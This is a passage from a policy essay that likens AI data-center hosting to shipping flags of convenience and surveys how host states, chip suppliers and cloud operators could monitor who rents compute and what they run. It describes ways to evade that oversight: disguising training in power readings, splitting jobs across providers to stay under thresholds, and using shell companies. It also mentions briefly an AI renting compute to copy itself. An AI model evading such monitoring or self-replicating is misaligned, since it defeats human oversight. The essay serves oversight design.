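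The FATF responded by changing its criteria in 2024. The change should spare many poor countries, but a launderer could favor a country that the FATF is unlikely to review. The lower standard that the judges in the seabed mining case refused to set would have carried the same risk. The FATF can still review a least developed country that poses a significant risk, which is a reasonable compromise if it does so before a lot of money has moved there.

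A related complaint is that the FATF goes easy on powerful countries. It decides by consensus, so a member with a few allies can delay or block a listing. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership. Its other grades were good enough to keep it out of the review, and in 2025 the US government exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has never put Russia on either of its current lists, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to. Politics can also keep a country on a list. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government had helped to keep Pakistan there.

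The FATF can reply that it has listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. Its new criteria also give priority to members and high-income countries. Tom Keatinge of the British think tank RUSI thinks this is not enough. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he calls for higher standards for the international financial centers that illicit money passes through. The new evaluation of the United States will be a good test of whether the FATF treats large and small countries alike, because it has told many smaller countries to fix problems with company ownership.

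The most serious objection is that all this effort may do little to reduce money laundering. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and that the rules cost banks and other firms more than a hundred times as much as governments recover. Both figures rest on rough guesses about how much criminals earn. They also leave out deterrence, because recovered funds don't include money that criminals never tried to move through a bank. But the FATF cannot show that laundering falls after a listing, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder in a given country.

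## Which shipping roles fit the states that host AI data centers

A shipowner can change a ship's flag within days, but a Kenyan exporter has to stay in Kenya when the FATF grey-lists the country. AI data centers are harder to move than a ship's registration but easier to move than the exporter's business. The more expensive it would be for a company to leave, the more the host state can demand of it. The table matches each role in shipping to its nearest equivalent in AI computing.

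| Shipping role | Closest match in AI compute | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The cluster: linked chips and the building around them | It stays put, while the work it does can move |
| Shipowner | The operator, or a tenant that builds for itself | A cloud tenant is more like a company that charters a ship |
| Flag state | The host state | It can enter the building and cut the power |
| Port state | The market state, the state that supplies the chips, or the operator's home state | The cluster never enters its territory |
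| Recognized organization | Private data center auditors | They certify security, not what tenants run |

### The ship and its owner

If a computing cluster is like a ship, the jobs it runs are like the cargo. Port inspectors look mainly for dangers in the ship itself, such as a lifeboat that the crew cannot launch, but the danger in a data center comes mostly from the jobs. A well-kept cluster can run a weather forecast or an AI agent that breaks into banks, and the racks look the same in both cases. A company can also copy an AI model to another country over a network without moving the cluster.

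The operator best matches the shipowner, since it decides where to build and often owns the chips. A cloud tenant resembles a charterer, which hires someone else's ship for a voyage or a few years. Some companies are both builder and tenant. Elon Musk's xAI plans to develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Leaving would cost xAI far more than it would cost a customer who rents chips by the hour.

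### The host state as flag state

A host state competes for business that could go elsewhere, and its law applies at the site. It earns money from taxes, land and electricity instead of registration fees. Some hosts also attract companies with tax breaks, as open registries do. India offers a 20-year tax holiday to foreign data center operators that serve customers worldwide, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the U.S. think tank Carnegie Endowment.

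But a host state has physical control over its data centers, which a flag state usually lacks over its ships. Panama can cancel the registration of a tanker in the South China Sea or ask another government to stop it, but the tanker can sail on in the meantime. To stop a cluster in Johor, Malaysia can send police or order the utility to cut the power. Officials in the UAE already direct state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority, and could presumably order them to restrict their power instead. A host state therefore has less excuse than a flag state for failing in its duty of due diligence.

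Cutting power to a data center is a crude remedy, though, because it stops every tenant. A government that cannot tell which tenant caused the harm has to either shut them all down or do nothing.

### Three candidates for the port state

Port inspections gave other governments some control over ships whose flag states were lax. Three kinds of government could do something similar for data centers.

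| Government | What it can see | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Market state | The finished service, and any records it demands as a condition of sale | Its customers |
| State that supplies the chips | Orders, license applications and shipments | New chips, spare parts and software support |
| Operator's home state | The operator's customer lists, bills and usage records | Permission to run certain business abroad |

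A market state gets its power the same way a port state does. An AI firm that sells in a market must follow its rules, such as the EU AI Act, whether or not the host state agrees. But a firm can avoid a strict market by not selling there, just as shadow fleet tankers avoid European ports. A market state also has little power over computing that never becomes a product for sale, such as when a company keeps a model for its own research or a government uses one to watch its citizens.

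Chip suppliers are harder to avoid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI computing depends on very few companies, including ASML, which makes chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Nvidia. They assume that a data center replaces its chips every four years, so its owner must keep returning to the supplier, much as a ship must keep returning to port. However, the supplier learns much less than a port inspector, because sales records show who bought the chips running in Johor but not who is using them. Port inspectors also enforce treaties that many countries have joined, whereas a government that restricts chip exports enforces its own policy.

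The operator's home state can get the most information, because an operator knows who pays for its chips and how many hours each customer uses. Under the nationality principle, the home state can demand these records wherever the data center is. This would work well for American companies, which account for most of the foreign investment with a known operator. It would not work for sites run by local companies, and it would be hard to use where nobody outside the host country knows who the operator is. The home state may also be reluctant to burden its own companies, since their foreign sites bring in money.

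The state that supplies the chips has the most leverage, and the operator's home state has the best information. The United States is often both, and it is also one of the largest markets. European port states had to pool their inspections because shipowners could take their business to a more lenient port, but the United States can do much alone. American priorities then largely determine which problems get attention. In the Megaspeed case, whether chips had gone to China took priority over what anyone was running on the chips in Johor.

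### Who could inspect for a host state

Operators already pay private auditors to certify that their data centers are secure and reliable. Like shipowners, they usually choose the auditor, so the arrangement has the same conflict of interest as ship classification. The auditors check things like locks, backup power and who can log in to the systems, but not what tenants run.

The other possibility is to make the operators responsible. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, an essay in Lawfare, expects governments to deputize large technology companies, as they have deputized banks to fight money laundering. An operator would know far more than a visiting auditor, but it would be checking its own customers. Either way, a host state would need someone independent to count failures and publish them by name, as the Paris MoU does for classification societies.

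### What it costs to leave

A cloud tenant can sometimes move as quickly as a ship changes its flag, by copying its model and data to another site and restarting its jobs there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared hourly prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips on Google's and Amazon's clouds. In January 2026, prices in most of the countries they studied were within 10% of one another, though South Korea's were 23% higher. A tenant who pays by the hour therefore loses little by changing countries. Larger tenants are less mobile because they often sign multi-year contracts to get lower prices, and tens of thousands of available chips are hard to find at short notice.

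Builders are much less mobile still. To estimate what matters to them, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries. Opening a U.S. site a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. That $10 billion is not the cost of construction. It is the present value of the site's revenue after costs, on these main assumptions:

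- The site operates for twelve years, after which it is worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.
- An hour on one chip initially earns $10, and the price falls as newer chips come out. Customers use 70% of the available hours.
- The owner replaces the chips every four years, and each generation is about as profitable as the last.
- Revenue is the same in every country.
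- The owner discounts future money at about 6% a year.

The discount rate explains nearly all of the $550 million. At 6%, $10 billion received a year later is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million. In the model, late revenue is thus postponed rather than lost. An AI developer could lose much more, because a late cluster can mean a late model and fewer customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is much harder to estimate than costs. If revenue were 5% higher, the life-cycle value would rise by about 8.5%, more than the UAE's 3.5% advantage over the United States in their rankings.

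Even so, the model gives a good idea of what builders care about. Doubling the price of electricity would cost a U.S. site $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million, each less than the cost of a year's delay. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE figure predates the war with Iran. A six-month delay and somewhat higher costs would put the UAE about 1.7% behind the United States, and a longer war would put it 7.8% behind.

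The model measures the cost of opening late, but it also helps show what leaving would cost. A 100-megawatt site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month. An owner who closed it and waited two years for a new one would give up more than $4 billion in revenue, though it would save some running costs. The owner could lose much less revenue by building in the new country first and moving when the chips were due for replacement. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost, and the owner has to replace them every few years anyway. A host state therefore has strong leverage over an owner for roughly one generation of chips.

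Before construction, a data center's builder has a stronger position than the host state because it can still choose another country. Once the builder has spent the money, it becomes easier to regulate and inspect, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. A host that waited until then to impose expensive rules would scare off the next builder, so it would do better to announce them in advance.

Such rules need not be expensive. Suppose a host state required every large site to keep records of its tenants and pay for outside audits, which together cost $5 million a year. At the model's discount rate and final valuation, this would reduce the site's life-cycle value by about $60 million before tax, roughly as much as opening six weeks late. A host that opens sites quickly could afford to supervise them fairly closely afterward. A slow approval process would hurt the host much more, even if its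 rules were weak.

### Data embassies and the Saudi draft law

A host state normally applies its own law, however weakly. With a data embassy, it agrees to let another country's law govern all or part of a data center. This makes the data center legally more like a ship, which remains under its flag state's law when far from home.

Estonia came up with the idea of a data embassy after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. In 2017, it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important government data there, under Estonian law. Monaco followed in 2021, also in Luxembourg, according to *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026). Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) reports that Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, sees the Estonian case as evidence that a state can exercise digital sovereignty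 outside its own territory. Estonia's arrangement carries little risk of becoming a flag of convenience, because Estonia is both the tenant and the government responsible for the tenant.

Some host states want to make a business of this. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, and Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Nighat calls both countries "sovereignty-sellers." The Saudi draft has three models, and CST (2025) says two are meant for large AI and cloud companies.

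A private hub would host a foreign government's own data and services under an agreement between the two countries. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* says the hub's staff, premises and equipment would have immunities detailed in that agreement. The closest parallel in shipping is a visiting warship, which port inspectors have no right to board. The guest country would be fully responsible for running the hub, though Saudi authorities could intervene in an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025), a Middle Eastern law firm.

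In an extended hub, a private operator would serve customers under a foreign country's law. That country would need an agreement with Saudi Arabia and would have to guarantee in writing that the operator followed the rules. This is stricter in one respect than an open ship registry, because the government would be vouching for a particular company. A flag state owes its duties under a general treaty and may know little about the shipowner.

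The virtual hub comes closest to a flag of convenience. A cloud company could designate a foreign country's law to govern its customers' content, including their software and data. That country's courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content. They could order the company to disclose or preserve it, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. The company could choose only a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated.

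That limit may not achieve much. An AI firm could set up a subsidiary in a small country with no AI rules and have it rent the chips. That country would then have exclusive jurisdiction over the content, even though it would have no inspector or building and might not know about the arrangement. Shipowners do something similar when they register each ship to a separate company. Pinsent Masons mentions agreements between governments for the private and extended hubs but not for the virtual hub.

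Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably believed that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state. The Council of Ministers could also end an arrangement to protect national security, giving customers at least 120 days to move their data. These powers are broad, and many host states don't promise to protect other states. But officials could use these powers only after learning of the harm, and they would have fewer ways to learn of it in a hub under foreign jurisdiction.

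The draft has not been enacted, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and Nighat still called it a draft in late August 2026. CMS adds that it would regulate only where companies may host data and under whose law, not AI systems.

Data center companies have come to Saudi Arabia without the law. The country had more than 60 working data centers by September 2026, and their capacity had grown from 68 megawatts in 2021 to about 440 in 2025 (Diaaeddine, *Saudi Arabia’s data center race*, 2026). The xAI site alone would more than double that capacity. Microsoft planned to open a group of data centers to customers in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November*, 2026), and Amazon planned to do the same in December (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia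 in December*, 2026). The chief executive of DataVolt, a Saudi developer, expects the kingdom to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within ten years (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world*, 2026). He attributes its prospects to energy, connectivity and geography, and does not mention foreign law.

Nighat doubts that data embassies give guest countries real independence. Microsoft helped Estonia build its data embassy, and Saudi Arabia is relying on Nvidia, Google and Oracle. If she is right, an embassy agreement can keep Saudi inspectors out of a server hall but would not make the guest country independent of the companies that supply the hall or the governments that regulate those companies.

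### Data centers at sea and in orbit

Some data centers could literally have a flag. The best-documented experiment at sea is Project Natick, in which Microsoft placed a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in 2018 and raised it in 2020. A Chinese company, Highlander, has run a commercial site off Hainan since 2023. *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) describes this site both as an underwater module and as a floating platform with about 400 server racks, so its exact form is unclear.

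Cables from the shore carried power and data to the Orkney capsule, and the Hainan module also depends on cables, so Britain or China could have disconnected its site from land. Both sites are also close to the coast, whereas the legal uncertainty mainly concerns sites farther out.

A country has full sovereignty only within 12 nautical miles of its coast, but it has economic rights out to 200. Chin and colleagues write that in most countries nobody has tested whether a coastal state has jurisdiction over computing equipment in this outer zone. UNCLOS gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over installations there that serve economic purposes, which probably covers a platform fixed to the seabed. A ship full of servers is a harder case, because its flag state would also have a claim. Beyond 200 miles, the flag state would have almost sole authority.

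Chin and colleagues advise companies to keep legally restricted data on land and use offshore sites for work such as AI training, "unconstrained by sovereignty obligations." Their advice concerns rules about where data may be stored. But it would put the work that matters most to people worried about dangerous training runs in the place with the least settled law.

Floating sites would also be easier to move. Workers can assemble and test a module with 20 racks on land and install it on a barge within weeks. If a coastal state then became stricter, the owner could tow the barge away. A large training cluster would be much harder to run in the open ocean, since it would need at least 100 megawatts of power, a fast connection and regular visits from repair crews. Ships would have to bring fuel and parts from a port, and that port's government could stop them.

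Under article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, proposes that regulators extend this principle to the data on board, so that a U.S.-licensed satellite would count as U.S. soil for privacy and export rules wherever it flies. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down. To qualify, an operator would have to prove that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

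Yaffe's company would benefit from this rule, but his argument is reasonable. A satellite can pass over Brazil and France within minutes, and no operator could switch from one country's data law to another's that quickly. The obvious risk is that a company could register its satellites in a country that does not supervise them.

Space law makes flags of convenience harder to use than the law of the sea does. Under article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space and must authorize and continually supervise them. Only a state that took part in the launch, for example by arranging it or providing the site, can register the satellite. An owner therefore cannot simply switch to the registry of an uninvolved state after a dispute with a regulator, although it could choose a lenient country before the launch.

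| Arrangement | Status | Whose law would mainly apply |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian and Monégasque data embassies in Luxembourg | Set up under agreements | The guest country's |
| Bahrain's data embassy law | Passed in 2018 | The guest country's |
| Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law | Draft, not in force | The guest country's or one the cloud company designates |
| Underwater capsule off Orkney | Ended in 2020 | Britain's |
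| Highlander's site off Hainan | In commercial use since 2023 | China's |
| Large AI cluster on the high seas | Hypothetical | The flag state's |
| "Digital flag state" rule for satellites | Proposed in February 2026 | The state of registry's |

### Should host states compete?

Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, first published in July 2025, recommends Singapore, Estonia, the UAE and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI companies because of their low taxes and light rules. It argues that governments serve people better when they have competitors, and that strict licensing mostly protects established firms such as OpenAI. As a warning to the United States, it cites the fall in the American share of world shipping capacity from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%.

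The restaurant comparison works for taxes and paperwork, where the company that chooses the country also gets the benefit, but not for safety. A diner who chooses a bad restaurant gets the bad meal, but if an AI firm chooses a careless host state, most of the harm may fall on people in other countries. The shipping statistic is also misleading. The American share was unusually high after the Second World War because of the country's huge wartime fleet, and high crew wages did much to drive owners away afterward. Even Singapore, the first country on the list, is less welcoming than the essay suggests. According to Chin and colleagues, it stopped approving new data centers on land from 2019 to 2022 because it could not accommodate more.

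Nussbaum fears the same competition. He imagines a company that wants to use AI to produce misinformation for an election in a neighboring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, runs the model in a rented data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey, so each country sees only one piece of the operation. He argues that shipowners have escaped strict rules even though their ships are huge and easy to track, so software companies should be able to escape them more easily.

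He is probably right about small users, but large clusters are harder to move than a ship, and so far most have not gone to lenient foreign hosts. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and China had another 14%. In shipping, by contrast, the three largest open registries hold about 45% of the world's tonnage.

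This could change as American sites run short of power and local opposition grows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe regulatory processes in the Gulf as "swift or nonexistent," and a country that competes on speed may be tempted to skip checks as well as paperwork. But most of the delays they found come from crowded electricity grids and shortages of equipment such as transformers. A host can fix those delays without giving up control over its tenants. It can approve a site in weeks and still require the operator to report who is using the chips once they are running.

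This competition would hardly affect Nussbaum's election company, because the company would not need a large cluster. It could rent a few chips by the hour from a cloud provider in almost any country, including one with strict rules, as long as nobody asked who the customer was.

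## Finding out who rents the chips and what they run

Unlike a port inspector, who can find faults by walking a ship's deck, an inspector in a data center can't tell what jobs the racks are running by looking at them. Most of what an outsider could learn about those jobs is in the operator's records, which still omit some of the most important facts.

### What an operator knows and what an inspector can check

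An operator knows from a customer's order how the chips are networked, and from its own bills how many chip-hours the customer has used. The bills let it estimate how many calculations a job has taken:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would perform about 10^25 operations in 29 days.

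| Fact | Operator | Host-state inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payments | Knows | Has to ask the operator |
| Who really owns the customer | Knows only if it checks | Can search company registers |
| Number of chips | Knows | Can count servers on a visit |
| Power use | Knows | Can ask the utility |
| Size and length of each job | Knows | Has to ask the operator |
| Whether a job trains a model or runs one | Can often infer | Can sometimes infer from detailed power readings |
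| Training data, purpose, the model's abilities | Usually can't see | Usually can't see |

Ordinary electricity records can help distinguish training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while power use for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. A site that draws as much power at 4 a.m. on Sunday as at noon on Monday may well be training a model. It could also be serving customers in many time zones, so the pattern is only a reason to ask questions.

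The last row of the table is the hardest to change because operators promise customers privacy. Some also sell "confidential computing," which makes it technically impossible for the operator to see a customer's data.

### Bank-style checks for cloud customers

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips. U.S. export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from using them remotely. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to close this gap with rules modeled on those for banks. Under their scheme, an operator would take these steps:

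1. It tracks each customer's total compute and starts the checks before the customer reaches a threshold that the government has set.
2. It collects the company's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it.
3. It compares this information with government registers and sanctions lists, and asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will rent it on to others.
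4. It watches for changes, such as a customer who planned to run a model but whose usage looks like training.
5. It reports high-risk customers to the U.S. Department of Commerce and keeps records of whom it accepted or refused.

Possible signs of a high-risk customer include close ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Another is coming from a country on the FATF's black list, so a government's failure to control money laundering could make it harder for its companies to rent AI chips.

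Egan and Heim prefer this approach to a ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, which they think would lose American companies business and push China to develop its own alternatives. Renting lets an operator cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. They expect few customers to reach the threshold, so the scheme should cost far less than its banking equivalent. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime.

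Banking also shows that a duty to report has little effect without penalties. U.S. regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

### Four roles for the operator

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went beyond identity checks and gave operators four roles in regulation.

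| Role | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data | Helps stop thieves from copying a model |
| Record keeper | Stores basic facts about customers and their usage | Helps investigators trace an incident to a customer |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims | Confirms that a customer reported a large training run |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Refuses a developer that lacks a required license |

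Airlines already do all four. They maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

Heim and colleagues argue that operators could probably tell whether a job is large-scale training, and how much compute it used, from data they mostly already have. But operators could not confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that future forms of confidential computing will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

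### What governments and companies have done since

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 adopted part of the banking model. It directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

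Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud companies tell Commerce when they suspect that customers linked to U.S. adversaries are misusing their services. Current law generally forbids the companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk.

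These reports would be voluntary. Moolenaar said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but nothing else in the announcement mentions such a duty. Removing the legal risk might lead a careful company to report more, but a company has little reason to volunteer information about a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars. The reports would go to Washington, so a host state would learn about a suspicious tenant only if U.S. officials passed on the warning. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access is a separate measure.

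Some AI developers have begun to disclose how they use compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify the figures.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed system in which AI companies log each job's chip-hours, user, model and type of work, then publish totals. They concede that the basic version would not work against companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

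### Detecting training from outside

An inspector who distrusts the operator's records needs an independent measurement. Power draw is a promising one because it rises and falls regularly during large training runs. Thousands of chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole site's power supply could pick out this rhythm. They simulated a data center with one dominant job and several small ones. When the operator did not try to hide anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs. It raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings in which the main job was inference.

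A day has 288 such recordings, so at that rate an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many recordings, which lowers the chance of wrongly accusing a site to roughly one in a thousand. They also simulated operators who tried to disguise training. The best disguise hid it in 73% of the recordings, but the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small-scale test, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

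The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, far more than a normal billing meter takes. All these detection rates come from simulated power data, which is the larger weakness. Other work with a regular cycle, including some kinds of inference, can cause false alarms.

The evidence from real hardware covers only single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. It also caught most attempts to disguise training, though one type was much harder to detect.

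The chip also reports its own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads it and could replay old readings. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably a permanent presence at the site.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result. The researchers reached 91% accuracy on the same recordings at a lower resolution. But on their own recordings, the version of the detector designed to resist disguises classified every sample of declared "prefill" as training. Prefill is the step in which a model processes a user's prompt before it answers. Some companies devote whole groups of servers to it, so an inspector who trusted this detector would accuse an honest company of training in secret.

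Power measurements are therefore good enough to justify an inspection but not a penalty. They are most useful to host states, which can order a meter installed on a power line in their own territory, while the operator's home state would need permission. If an operator's records list only inference and the meter shows a month of training, the host state knows which records to demand.

### Shell companies and split jobs

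A customer's legal name may reveal little about who controls the customer, since many of the firms that set up companies do not ask for proper identification. The U.S. register of beneficial owners, which was planned when Egan and Heim wrote, no longer covers American companies, so it will not show who controls them.

Large jobs cost millions of dollars. A shell company has to get that money from somewhere, and the payment usually passes through a bank that has to identify its own customers. Operators may therefore learn more by asking where the money comes from than by reading a certificate of incorporation.

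Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to rent computing on its own, for example to copy itself. Requiring customers to be registered companies with identifiable owners would make this harder, though a person could still act as a front for the AI.

When the United States made banks report transactions above $10,000 a day, some customers divided their money among several accounts or days to avoid being reported. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several cloud companies, running the jobs at the same time or one after another, so that each company would see a customer below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to assume that one actor might be coordinating many apparently separate customers.

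Detecting a large job split among several cloud companies requires combining their records. Competing companies may break U.S. antitrust law if they share customer information, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Having each company report to a public authority instead would avoid much of this difficulty, but a developer could still split its work between countries. Financial intelligence units in 166 jurisdictions exchange information through the Egmont Group. AI computing has no comparable network, so Malaysia and Saudi Arabia could each host part of a job without either government learning of the whole.

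### Operators that are their own tenants

Know-your-customer checks assume that the operator and the customer are different companies, but often they are not. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI typically get their computing from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In such cases, the operator already knows who the customer is and has a strong incentive to protect it.

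Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by not counting itself as a customer. The company would still be reporting on itself, so a host state would need outside auditors or its own power readings, especially at a site that an AI firm builds mainly for its own use.

### Trade secrets

AI firms keep many details of their training secret from competitors, and they have some reason to distrust inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to reconstruct the design of a model and even its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A sensor that helps a government detect training could also help it steal a model. Saudi Arabia, for example, owns an AI company that might want to know how a foreign tenant trains its systems.

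The best way to protect tenants' confidential information is to collect less of it. A meter on the site's main power line should reveal far less about a model than a probe on each chip. Egan and Heim would likewise use chip-hours, the type of cluster and the way the chips are networked, without examining the customer's code or data. An inspector could not determine from these records whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but a tenant could not reasonably call them a threat to its business.

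### Host states without trained inspectors

Few governments employ people who can interpret a training log. A host state could hire a private firm to do this, as flag states hire classification societies, provided the state chose and paid the firm itself.

Inspections could begin with checks that need no knowledge of AI. Customs officials could count the chips that entered the country, the operator could report how many it had installed, and the utility could supply the site's power use. An H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, so 10,000 of them need roughly 15 megawatts. If the operator reports 10,000 chips and the site regularly draws 30 megawatts, an official can ask what else is running there. An accountant and an electrical engineer could do most of this work. Malaysia, which has no import permits for AI chips, would have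 to reconstruct the import count from ordinary customs declarations.

### Is 10^26 operations the right threshold?

Governments often use training compute to decide which models need attention. Biden's order and SB 53, a 2025 California AI safety law, both set their main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

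On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI, and some used far less compute. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it believes this would affect Anthropic more than most competitors.

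The company had expected otherwise. In early 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

The disclosure set off a debate about whether monitoring compute can still work. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the figures include the later stages of training as well as the first. backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on watching large clusters, because smaller, unwatched ones may already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether this is so depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and Nesov guesses that a model as capable as Claude Fable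 5 would still need about 10^26 operations even with newer methods.

Both are partly right. A threshold of 10^26 is too high to identify every frontier model, but training one still takes a lot of chips. The table shows the estimated resources needed to reach three possible thresholds in 90 days, using H100s at 40% of peak speed and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The last column compares the number of chips with the world's total AI computing power, which was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

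| Operations | H100 chips for 90 days | Rent | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | $1.4 million | 0.0016% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million | 0.016% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million | 0.16% |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 reduces the cluster an inspector has to notice from 32,000 chips to 3,200. The smaller cluster would need only about 5 megawatts, roughly 1% of Saudi Arabia's data center capacity in 2025. Many more sites would need supervision, and a cluster would be easier to hide among them.

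A low computing threshold suits a know-your-customer scheme better than a licensing system. Safety tests and outside audits are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for the most capable models, but an identity check is cheap. A government could require one at 10^24 operations, since a company that spends over a million dollars on computing can be expected to show who owns it. Egan and Heim proposed starting with a threshold at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it as training became more efficient.

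Another option is to measure the model instead of the compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but not what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where it practices tasks such as writing code. A host state acting alone could also make little use of it, because an inspector would need the tenant's cooperation to measure it. Compute remains the better trigger for identity checks, while tests of the model's abilities are a better basis for deciding what the tenant may do with it.

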